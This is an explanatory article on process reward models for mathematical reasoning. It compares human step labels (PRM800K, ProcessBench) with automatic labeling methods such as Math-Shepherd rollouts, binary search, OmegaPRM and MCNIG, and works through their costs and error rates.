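# Automatically Labeled Process Reward Models for Multi-Step Reasoning

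## Outcome rewards, process rewards and the cost of human step labels

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution to a problem. Researchers use the scores to choose among several solutions and to train the language models that write them. A PRM learns from solutions whose steps are already labeled. Most of the early work concerns mathematics, where many problems have known answers that a program can check. In the founding experiments of 2022 and 2023, people labeled the steps by hand. Checking mathematics line by line takes skilled people a lot of time, so much of the later research has looked for ways to have language models supply the labels.

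### Steps, policies and rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When prompted to reason, it writes intermediate work before its final answer. Researchers split this text into steps, usually at line breaks, so a step is typically one line or short paragraph. Where to split is a convention, and Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* that a step can in extreme cases be a single token or the entire response, depending on how much text each reward covers.

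In reinforcement learning, the language model that writes the solutions is called the policy. Given the problem and the steps so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next step. During training, the policy writes many solutions, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make highly rewarded text more probable. The aim is to maximize the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the reward for step t and T is the number of steps.

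With an outcome reward, everything in that sum depends on the final answer: a program compares it with the known answer and returns 1 or 0. With a process reward, each step earns a number of its own. The two can disagree even on very easy problems. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day; how many masks does he use every two days? One language model answered in two steps:

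1. Three outings times two masks makes 6 masks every day.
2. There are "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 masks every two days.

The answer, 12, and the multiplication are both correct, but the reason given for multiplying by two is nonsense. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks, while a process reward marks the first step correct and the second incorrect.

Either kind of reward can come from a trained model. An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a whole solution and predicts whether its final answer is right. A program can check an answer only when the correct one is already known, but an ORM trained on solved problems can score solutions to new ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines an ORM's output as a single reward R(p, τ), computed from the problem p and the solution τ. A PRM computes a reward for each step i,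 R(p, τ₁…τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ), from the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself. Both are commonly trained as classifiers. The model outputs a probability r, and the training loss is −log r if the label is 1 and −log(1 − r) if the label is 0. For a PRM, the loss is summed over the steps.

ORMs and PRMs can be built in nearly the same way, but their labels differ in cost. A program can label a million solutions for an ORM as long as the problems come with answers. A PRM needs a person or an automated method to judge every step.

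### Reasoning errors behind right answers: GSM8K, 2022

The face-mask solution comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. The DeepMind team used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and a 70-billion-parameter base model. They reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step, which the team estimated by having people check 200 such solutions per system.

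The prompt for the most outcome-based policy contained only five worked examples. The policy generated 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those with the right answer, repeating this for several rounds. They trained the process-based policy to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, the researchers used majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. With one, they weighted each solution's vote by its score.

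| Training of the policy | Selection at test time | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on right answers | Majority voting | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority voting | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on right answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
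| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The two kinds of supervision gave nearly equal final-answer accuracy, and the outcome-based policy needed only a few tokens of human-written answer per problem, while imitation needed hundreds. The outcome-based policy's reasoning was clearly worse, but the trace error rates are noisy. Its error rate of 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, or as high as 31.7% if only one did. Imitation's 11.4% could likewise be anywhere from 4.8% to 18.0%. These ranges overlap, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

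The ORM did almost as well as the PRM, even on trace error, even though it had never seen a step label. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the ORM learned to check steps because a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warn against generalizing this result, because a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer in grade-school arithmetic. The comparison between the two reward models was also uneven, since the PRM had human labels for just 1,560 solutions and the team started its training from the ORM's parameters.

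### More labels and harder problems: MATH, 2023

The following year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used a stronger base model (GPT-4 before any reinforcement learning), far more human labels and a harder dataset, MATH, which consists largely of competition problems. They kept the policy fixed and compared only how well the reward models picked solutions. In their best-of-N test, the policy writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them all, and a program checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one.

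Best-of-N needs one score per solution, but a PRM produces one per step, so the team multiplied the step probabilities to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Three steps at 0.9 give 0.73; if the last score drops to 0.2, the product falls to 0.16. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference (77.6% of problems solved, against 78.2% with the product).

On 500 held-out MATH problems, with N = 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM's choices were right 78.2% of the time, the ORM's 72.4% and majority voting's 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with N. The PRM also led on 234 questions (the paper's text gives 224) from recent high-school calculus, chemistry and physics exams and mathematics contests, which came out too late to be in the base model's training data. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

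These figures do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and consisted of random samples, while the PRM's was heavily skewed toward solutions with wrong answers. Human labels were too expensive for a matched experiment, so Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM in place of human labelers to train much smaller models. They trained three reward models on identical sets of solutions, one with the large PRM's step labels, one with its labels for whole solutions, and one with final-answer checks. The model trained on step labels performed best at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

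This is the cleaner of the two results. It is also an early case of one model labeling steps for another, although the labeling model was trained on human labels.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to credit assignment. A failing mark on a twenty-line solution doesn't show which line was wrong, and it carries little information on hard problems, where most attempts fail somewhere. They attribute the near-tie on GSM8K to the amount of data. In their own results, a small number of step labels performs about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels perform better once there are more of them. That seems plausible, but the two experiments also measured different things. DeepMind had people read the reasoning behind correct answers, while OpenAI counted only final answers, so its results don't show how many of the 78.2% relied on a flawed step.

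In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI also argued for process supervision on safety grounds, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse.

Both datasets have since become easy. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2025) reports that a model with only 7 billion parameters reached 96.7% on GSM8K and 87.1% on MATH using majority voting over eight solutions.

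### How people labeled PRM800K

OpenAI released the human labels used to train its PRM as a dataset called PRM800K. It contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Later researchers have trained models on it and compared automatic labels against it.

The labelers saw a problem, its final answer and a solution by the GPT-4 policy, one step at a time. The researchers did not show them a reference solution, to avoid biasing them toward one route. They marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The task ended at the first negative step.

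Stopping at the first error saves labor and avoids having to judge the steps that follow from it. If a solution derives x = 2 where x should be 3, and then does flawless algebra with the 2, whether those later lines count as correct is a judgment call. Stopping early also kept the comparison with outcome labels simple, since both kinds of label carry the same information about a sound solution, and for a flawed one the step labels add only the location of the first error.

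To get more from each hour of labeling, the team mostly showed people solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, which meant the PRM had misjudged at least one step. They collected most of the data in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. In the small-scale experiments, a similar selection method made labels about 2.6 times as efficient as random choice. Selecting solutions this way also skewed the dataset toward wrong answers, so only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly, although 73.1% of the steps are correct.

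### Scoring the search for the first error

A best-of-N test grades only final answers, so a PRM can do well on it while missing errors in the reasoning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests error detection more directly, using 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the Olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or judged the whole solution sound, and the model has to do the same. A PRM's prediction is usually the first step that scores below a threshold, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets at 0.5.

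The test yields two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and the other is the share of sound solutions that it passes. ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed) × (accuracy on sound) ÷ (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on sound)

Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on 860,000 automatically labeled solutions and tested it on the OlympiadBench part. It found the first error in 12.7% of the flawed solutions and passed 41.3% of the sound ones. The F1, which is the harmonic mean of these two numbers, is 19.4. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower number. A model that approves everything scores 0% on flawed solutions and 100% on sound ones, which gives an ordinary average of 50 but an F1 of 0. The same team also trained a PRM on PRM800K, with less than a third as many solutions. That model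 found the first error in 35.7% of the flawed solutions and passed 87.3% of the sound ones, for an F1 of 50.7.

The expert marks also show how often solutions reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues took their solutions from twelve openly available models of 2024. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Outcome labels therefore misdescribe the reasoning most often on the hardest problems. The ORM and PRM may have matched so closely in the 2022 experiment largely because GSM8K is easy.

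### Why researchers turned to automatic labels

Human labels are also harder to get for harder problems. Even for grade-school arithmetic, Uesato and colleagues accepted only 21 of 91 candidate annotators after a qualifying test, and they later discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. The remaining annotators agreed 92% of the time on the first wrong step in the training solutions. When they judged solutions with right answers, their agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level) was only 0.34. Annotators of these solutions have no wrong answer to signal that there is a mistake to find, even though step labels add the most for such solutions.

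To label steps for PRM800K, candidates had to match the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions, and labelers faced more hidden checks as they worked. They produced 1,085,590 labels. About a quarter were excluded from training because they came from quality checks or from steps that the labeler could not finish judging.

ProcessBench required annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. Even with reference solutions, they hesitated when they were unsure of the correct approach. Three annotators labeled each solution, and up to two more labeled it if the first three disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. The first three annotators had agreed on fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept.

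Human labels can also become outdated, because they describe the mistakes of one policy at one time, and a new policy or subject may need new labels. Zhang and colleagues say the prohibitive cost of annotation pushed researchers toward automatic methods, and *R-PRM* (2025) still describes training data for PRMs as extremely scarce. In December 2023, within months of PRM800K, *Verify and Reinforce LLMs Step-by-step without Human Annotations* (2023) introduced Math-Shepherd, a method that, like an ORM, needs only a set of problems with known final answers. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the known answer replaces the human label.

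## Labeling a step by finishing the solution many times

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023) takes its central idea from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program judges a position by playing on from it many times and counting the wins. The paper treats a half-finished solution like such a position. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so nobody checks the step itself.

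### The procedure

For problems with known answers, the labeling works as follows:

1. A policy writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program splits each solution into steps.
3. A model called the completer receives the problem and the solution up to and including one step. It writes N continuations, each running through to a final answer. These continuations are called rollouts.
4. A program compares each rollout's answer with the known one.
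5. The program turns the results into a label for the step, then repeats the process for the next step.

If a₁ … a_N are the answers that the rollouts from step i reach, and a* is the known answer, the two standard labels are:

soft label: yᵢ = (number of rollouts with aⱼ = a*) ÷ N

hard label: yᵢ = 1 if aⱼ = a* for at least one rollout, otherwise 0

The soft label estimates the value of that point in the solution, which is the probability that the completer reaches the right answer from there. The hard label records only whether any rollout succeeded. Both formulas remain the usual starting point, including in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026).

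In the original experiment, two policies, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion, each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The completer was LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, with N = 8.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same method in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* and named it Model-induced Process Supervision (MiPS). They used Google's PaLM 2 models, with the same model writing both the solutions and the rollouts. The main difference is that MiPS trains the reward model on soft labels, while Math-Shepherd uses hard ones.

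### A worked example

A baker makes 5 trays of 12 rolls, sells 45 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does the baker fill? The known answer is 5, because 60 − 45 = 15 and 15 ÷ 3 = 5. Suppose a policy gets the subtraction wrong, and the completer then produces these (invented) results with N = 8:

| Step | Rollouts that reach 5 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The baker makes 5 × 12 = 60 rolls. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
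| 2. After the sale, 60 − 45 = 25 rolls remain. | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3. 25 ÷ 3 is 8, with 1 roll left over. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. The baker fills 8 bags. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Step 1 is correct, but one of its rollouts fails because the completer makes a mistake later. Step 2 is wrong, but two of its rollouts redo the subtraction and reach the correct answer. Those two successes give step 2 a hard label of 1, so the hard labels place the first error at step 3. The soft labels fall sharply at step 2, where the mistake is.

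Once step 3 has a label of 0, a label for step 4 adds nothing. The labelers of PRM800K similarly stopped at the first error, and Zhang and colleagues removed all steps after the first 0 from their training data. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) works through each solution from the beginning and stops sampling at the first step from which no rollout succeeds, which also saves computation.

### Hard labels or soft labels

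Soft labels carry more information than hard labels, but early experiments showed little difference between the two. Math-Shepherd found no substantial difference in the resulting reward models and chose hard labels for convenience, because a language model can learn them with its ordinary training procedure, by predicting one of two marker tokens after each step. Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on each kind of label, and both scored an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. They suspect that noise in the labels hid any difference.

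The MiPS experiments suggest that whether soft or hard labels work better depends on how the PRM's step scores are combined. On GSM8K, with three 7-billion-parameter base models, soft labels worked better when a solution's score was its highest step score, and hard labels worked better when it was the lowest. The best soft-label setup beat the best hard-label setup by 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that soft labels are too low because an imperfect completer sometimes fails even from a correct step, while hard labels are too high because one success counts as much as eight.

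*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives examples of the second problem from geometry questions. Steps with plain mistakes, such as a misread length, often had a success rate of 1 in 16, so the hard rule labeled them correct. A higher threshold would catch these cases. In the baker example, requiring more than half of the rollouts to succeed would correctly put the first error at step 2. But on a difficult problem, most rollouts from a sound step may fail, and the higher threshold would then mislabel it.

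Soft labels are also noisy when N is small. If the completer's true chance of success from a step is 0.5, a soft label from eight rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.18, so values of 0.375 and 0.625 are both common. With 32 rollouts, the standard deviation is still 0.09. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) argues that a PRM trained to match the exact fraction may fit this noise, and proposes treating the label as a count of K successes in N trials. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) defends training on the fraction directly, arguing that uncertain labels near 0.5 influence the model less than labels near 0 or 1.

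### Where one step ends and the next begins

*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) defines a step as the smallest unit of reasoning, such as one calculation or deduction. In practice, most teams split solutions at line breaks or blank lines and rely on the policy to put one operation on each line. The reference solutions in MATH don't have one step per line, so the MiPS team had GPT-4 rewrite them that way and trained the policy on the rewritten versions.

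The choice matters because each boundary costs N rollouts, and some boundaries yield little information. If a line only restates the problem, the success rate before and after it will be about the same. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, therefore split solutions where the policy was least sure what to write next. They looked at the probability that the policy gave to each token it wrote and cut at the lowest 2%. (They took the figure of 2% from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of how much human thinking is deep thinking, which is a thin basis for a rule about tokens.)

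Line breaks were poor markers of these uncertain points. Only 2.7% of the low-confidence tokens were newlines, while 21% were inside mathematical expressions, which made up just 3.85% of the text. In code, the method divided an average answer of 14.4 lines into only 5.69 steps, cutting the number of rollouts by about 60%.

In three of four tests, a PRM trained on these steps chose better solutions than two PRMs trained on conventional steps. The training sets and base models also differed, so the tests don't show how much of the gain came from the splitting method. Line breaks are still the common choice. Zhang and colleagues, for example, split a dataset of millions of solutions at blank lines.

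### Checking the labels against human judgment

To check the labels, the Math-Shepherd team labeled 160 steps by hand from solutions to GSM8K training problems and had several completers label the same steps. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and N = 4, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. Agreement fell as N rose further, which the team attributes to false positives, since every extra rollout gives a flawed step another chance to reach the right answer. The soft labels, however, moved closer to the human labels as N increased.

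The team also tested two older automatic methods, which Yifei Li and colleagues had proposed in 2022. Both compare a step with a human-written reference solution. The first uses an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, and accepts a step if the model matches it to any reference step. The second is a rule that accepts a step if the number in it matches the number in a reference step.

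| Labeling method | Model | Agreement with human labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | DeBERTa | 61.3 |
| Entailment | LLaMA2-13B | 75.6 |
| Matching numbers | none | 75.0 |
| Rollouts, N = 4 | LLaMA2-13B | 85.0 |

Rollouts clearly outperformed both older methods, even when the entailment method ran on the same model. They also need only a final answer, so nobody has to write out a solution. A plausible reason for the gap in performance is that the older methods would reject a correct step that takes a route not in the reference solution.

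The 86% figure calls for caution. It is based on 160 steps, so the margin of error is about five percentage points in either direction. The completer had already trained on these questions through MetaMATH, a dataset built partly from the same GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd also labeled its actual training data with a 7-billion-parameter completer and N = 8, whereas the 86% came from a 70-billion-parameter model and N = 4.

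Errors also add up over a solution. If each label is right 86% of the time and the errors are independent, all the labels in a five-step solution are right only 47% of the time. Ding and colleagues later found similar error rates when they checked labels against the expert marks in ProcessBench. With eight rollouts per step, the position of the first error was mislabeled in 51.8% of solutions when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the completer and 56.2% when Llama-3.1-8B was. These rates are high for training data, even though ProcessBench is much harder than GSM8K and a solution counts as wrong if the labels miss the first error by a single step.

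### Choosing the completer

In the GSM8K check, larger completers and better training data both gave labels closer to the human ones. The Math-Shepherd team trained LLaMA2-70B on three sets of problems: the original GSM8K training set, the larger MetaMATH set, and the original set without the questions behind the 160 test steps. The third version was markedly worse than the other two. The team concludes that a completer should learn the questions in advance. That is workable for a fixed training set, but it also means that labels for unfamiliar problems will probably be worse than the published accuracy suggests.

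*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared newer completers on 50 problems from PRM800K, with eight rollouts per step. Two models with 7 billion parameters produced hard labels that agreed with the human labels 78.2% and 80.1% of the time. Two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters reached 84.7% and 83.4%, about five percentage points higher on average.

As a baseline for these percentages, a program that labeled every step in PRM800K as correct would agree with people about 88% of the time, if neutral steps count as correct, because the same team found that only 12% of the steps are bad. The 50 problems may have had a different mix, but when most steps are correct, overall agreement is a weak test of whether the labels catch the flawed steps, which is what matters for training a PRM.

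Strong completers can be bad at that. When the Athena team used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length and check its own work, more than 98% of the steps were labeled as correct, because the model usually fixed the mistakes it was given and still reached the right answer. The Math-Shepherd team expected stronger models to keep improving the labels. This was true of the models of 2023, but it stops being true once a completer can recover from most errors.

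There is also some evidence that labels work best for the model they came from. Liu and colleagues trained a Mistral-based PRM on data from a stronger Llama-based policy, which had written both the solutions and the rollouts. This PRM was worse at choosing solutions than the same PRM trained on data from a weaker Mistral-based policy. Because the solutions changed along with the labels, it's unclear which change mattered. Using one policy to write both the solutions and the rollouts, as is common, avoids this question and makes the soft label an estimate of the policy's own chance of success.

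### Which questions can be used

The method needs a known final answer to compare the rollouts with. In this basic form, it therefore cannot label steps in proofs or in responses to open-ended questions with no single correct answer. For programming problems, a set of tests can replace the answer, as in MiPS and AdaptiveStep.

The answer must also be hard to guess. The Athena team removed all proof and true-or-false problems and rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones. With four options, random guessing gives a 90% chance that at least one of eight rollouts is right, so the hard label would be almost meaningless. Wrong reference answers also corrupt the labels, because correct rollouts are then counted as failures. Ding and colleagues found that adding certain machine-written problems to their data made the PRM significantly worse, and they suspect that many of those problems had wrong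 answers or no solution.

The labels are also unreliable when a problem is too hard or too easy for the completer. If the completer can't solve the problem at all, every rollout fails and even a correct first step gets a label of 0. If the problem is too easy, nearly every rollout succeeds, including those that start from a mistake. Ding and colleagues conclude that the completer's ability should match the problem's difficulty, and they estimate the match by having the model attempt each problem many times from scratch.

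Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReARTeR*, use such a test to decide what to do with each question. Their system answers multi-step factual questions with the help of Wikipedia. It first attempts each question five times:

- If some attempts succeed and others fail, the question goes on to step labeling, which uses binary search to find the first error.
- If every attempt fails, a stronger model, GPT-4o, takes over.
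- If every attempt succeeds, or if GPT-4o fails every time as well, the team discards the question.

Using a stronger model keeps some hard questions in the training set that would otherwise yield only zeros. To test the whole data recipe, Sun and colleagues replaced it with ordinary rollout labeling. Across four sets of questions and two answering models, the full recipe raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the stronger model from that of the binary search.

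### How many rollouts a dataset takes

Most of these teams used eight rollouts per step. Sun and colleagues used five, and the MiPS team used 32 for GSM8K and eight for MATH. The total number of rollouts is the product of the number of problems, solutions per problem, steps per solution and rollouts per step. Labeling the steps of a ten-step solution with N = 8 takes 80 rollouts, whereas labeling its outcome takes a single comparison of answers.

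MiPS used 32 solutions for each of its 5,000 GSM8K problems, with an average of 4.5 steps per solution and 32 rollouts per step. That makes about 23 million rollouts for a modest set of grade-school problems. Eight rollouts per step would have brought the total to under 6 million.

The Math-Shepherd dataset has more and longer solutions. If these averaged as many steps as the MiPS solutions (4.5 for GSM8K and 11 for MATH), they would contain about 3.7 million steps, more than four times the number of labels in PRM800K, and would have taken about 30 million rollouts to label.

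Later datasets are larger still. Zhang and colleagues began with about 500,000 questions and six to eight solutions to each, and eventually labeled 3 million solutions with eight rollouts per step. At ten steps per solution, that comes to 240 million rollouts, minus whatever they saved by stopping early.

Each rollout may be hundreds of words long, so generating them takes considerable computing time. Labeling 300,000 solutions with the standard method took the Athena team 20 days on eight graphics processors, or 3,840 processor-hours. Training the PRM on those labels took 12 hours on the same machine.

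## Reducing the cost of step labels

The standard method runs eight rollouts for every step, but training a PRM on a flawed solution mainly requires knowing which step is the first wrong one. A search can find that step without testing all the others. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, an algorithm built on this idea at Google. Several methods from 2026 use no rollouts.

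### Binary search for the first error

The search begins with a solution whose final answer is wrong, so there should be an error somewhere in it. It then proceeds much as people look up a word in a printed dictionary:

1. The completer writes k rollouts from the middle step.
2. If at least one rollout reaches the known answer, the algorithm treats every step so far as correct and continues in the second half. If none does, it continues in the first half, which includes the middle step.
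3. It repeats this on the remaining half until only one step is left, and labels that step the first error.

Each test halves the range, so a solution with M steps takes about log₂ M tests. At k rollouts per test, that is k × log₂ M rollouts, compared with k × M for testing every step. With M = 16 and k = 8, the search takes 32 rollouts instead of 128.

Binary search saves less when compared with a labeler that tests the steps in order and stops at the first failure, as SCAN does. If the first error is equally likely to be at any of the 16 steps, that labeler runs 8.5 tests on average, or 68 rollouts, and binary search saves about half of them.

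Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) refined the search with EpicPRM, described in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*. They examined 22,000 wrong solutions and found that the first error tends to come earlier in harder problems. EpicPRM therefore makes its first test a quarter of the way through the solution on the hardest problems and three quarters of the way through on easy ones. It also adjusts the number of rollouts to the problem, starting at 16 and adding more until over ten attempts from the question alone succeed. The team reports using 64% less computation than testing the steps in order.

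Binary search finds the step where a solution goes wrong, so it doesn't help with solutions that reach the right answer. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a dataset for problems with images. The team ran the search on about 553,000 solutions with wrong answers, then added about 180,000 with right answers and marked all their steps correct. This requires no search, but it also marks flawed steps as correct if they happened to lead to the right answer.

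### How one wrong verdict misplaces the error

The search relies on the assumptions that no rollout can reach the right answer once the solution contains an error, and that at least one rollout will succeed if every step so far is correct. Luo and colleagues state both assumptions, but real completers violate them.

Suppose the first error in a 16-step solution is at step 5. The search tests step 8, and one of the eight rollouts corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer. The search then treats steps 1 to 8 as correct. It tests steps 12, 10 and 9, where every rollout fails, and reports step 9 as the first error. Steps 5 to 8 get false positive labels. A labeler working in order would have stopped at step 5 if all eight rollouts from there had failed.

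Such repairs can cause trouble even when they are rare. If each rollout has a 5% chance of fixing the mistake, at least one of eight will fix it 34% of the time.

The opposite mistake places the error too early. If the first error is at step 12 but all eight rollouts from step 8 fail because the problem is hard, the search reports step 8 or an earlier step. Binary search is less prone to this mistake than testing in order, because it tests only three of the eleven correct steps (8, 10 and 11). Testing in order covers all eleven unless a false alarm stops it sooner.

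EpicPRM reduces the damage from repairs by asking more of each test. It compares the success rate after a step with the success rate from the bare question, and accepts the step only if the ratio is above 0.5. If six of eight attempts succeed from the question and one of eight from step 8, the ratio is 0.17, and the search correctly looks for the error in the first half. (EpicPRM's actual estimate also takes into account how probable the completer found each rollout.)

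### OmegaPRM's search tree

A binary search produces dozens of rollouts but uses only their final answers. OmegaPRM keeps the rollouts. Many of them are wrong solutions that begin with the same correct steps as the original, so the algorithm can search them for errors too. This builds a tree of partial solutions that branches wherever rollouts diverge.

Each node s holds the question, the steps so far and all the rollouts written from that point. It also stores three statistics:

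- N(s), the number of times the algorithm has selected a rollout from this node
- MC(s), the node's soft label
- Q(s, r), a score for each rollout r, which estimates how useful it would be to search

The score is

Q(s, r) = α^(1 − MC(s)) × β^(length of r ÷ L)

with α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500 tokens. The first factor is largest when most rollouts from the node succeed. A wrong answer from such a promising point reveals a mistake that the policy usually avoids, and Luo and colleagues expect a PRM to learn most from these mistakes. Lightman and colleagues had similar reasons for showing their labelers convincing wrong answers. The second factor penalizes long rollouts. For a rollout of 250 tokens, Q is 0.87 if seven of the node's eight rollouts succeed and 0.52 if only one does.

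Always taking the highest Q would keep the search in a few parts of the tree, so the algorithm adds a bonus for nodes it has seldom visited:

U(s) = c × √(total visits to all nodes) ÷ (1 + N(s)), with c = 0.125

After 100 visits in total, the bonus is 1.25 for an unvisited node and 0.25 for one with four visits. Each round then has three stages:

1. Select. The algorithm takes the rollout with the highest Q + U from a pool. The pool holds rollouts only from nodes where some attempts succeeded and others failed.
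2. Search. It runs a binary search on that rollout and adds the points it tested to the tree, up to the first error.
3. Update. It recalculates the statistics and puts suitable new rollouts into the pool.

In the paper's example, the search tests steps 4, 6 and 7 and finds success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so step 7 is the first error. The search adds the rollouts from steps 4 and 6 to the pool because both sets contain successes and failures. Only a link between two nodes one step apart can be used as a training example, so the link from step 6 to step 7 qualifies, but the four-step link from the question to step 4 does not.

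Luo and colleagues ran the algorithm on the 12,000 training questions from MATH. They first had the model attempt each question 32 times and dropped the questions it solved every time or not at all. They used eight rollouts per test and at most 100 searches per question. They ignored line breaks and let the search stop at any stretch of text shorter than a sixteenth of an average solution, so a "step" in this dataset can begin or end mid-sentence.

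### What the 75-fold gain counts

With the same computing budget, the step-by-step method produced 200,000 data points and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. The team trained a PRM on a random 1.5 million of OmegaPRM's data points, and in their tests it outperformed PRMs trained on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd.

The figure of 75 is the increase in training examples per unit of computing, not the reduction in computing needed to find an error. For a 16-step solution, binary search reduces the number of rollouts by a factor of 4, and solutions would need about 700 steps for that factor to reach 75. In *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens a model has to process under each method and got 4.8 billion for Math-Shepherd and 820 million for OmegaPRM, a factor of about 6.

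It is unclear whether reusing rollouts accounts for the rest of the reduction. Reuse avoids generating one new solution per search, but the search itself still takes 32 rollouts. Starting later searches partway through a solution helps somewhat more, because they have fewer steps to cover.

A rough calculation suggests that the two methods' data points differ in kind. At eight rollouts per label, 200,000 labels take 1.6 million rollouts. To get 15 million data points from a similar budget, OmegaPRM would need about nine from every rollout, even though a single test uses eight rollouts. The number makes sense only if most data points are steps that were never tested individually, such as the steps of rollouts that reached the right answer. Luo and colleagues give no breakdown. A factor of 4 to 6 is a safer estimate of what the search saves in labeling a given solution.

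### Scoring the answer instead of writing rollouts

A language model can compute the probability it assigns to a given text without generating anything. Royer and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and IBM, base their step labels on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after each step. This requires processing only a few tokens, while a rollout may require hundreds.

Their method, Monte Carlo Net Information Gain (MCNIG), first samples many complete solutions to a question and sorts the final answers into correct and wrong ones. Let Iᵢ(y) be the log-probability that the model gives to answer y after reading the question and the first i steps. Then

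NetInfoᵢ = (highest Iᵢ among correct answers) − (highest Iᵢ among wrong answers)

MCNIGᵢ = NetInfoᵢ − NetInfo₀

A step gets the label 1 if its MCNIG is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The team chooses a separate threshold for each subject so that the step labels, combined over a solution, best predict whether its final answer is right.

The correct answer to the baker problem is 5, and the flawed solution leads to 8. Suppose (with invented numbers) that before any step the log-probabilities are −2.0 for "5" and −2.5 for "8", so NetInfo₀ is 0.5. After the correct first step they are −1.2 and −2.6, so NetInfo rises to 1.4 and the gain over NetInfo₀ is 0.9. After the faulty subtraction they are −3.5 and −0.9, so NetInfo falls to −2.6 and the gain is −3.1. With a threshold of 0, the method places the error at step 2, which the hard labels missed.

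The measure still depends on the final answer, so a step with bad reasoning would pass if it makes the right answer more probable, as "2 days in a day" does in the face-mask solution.

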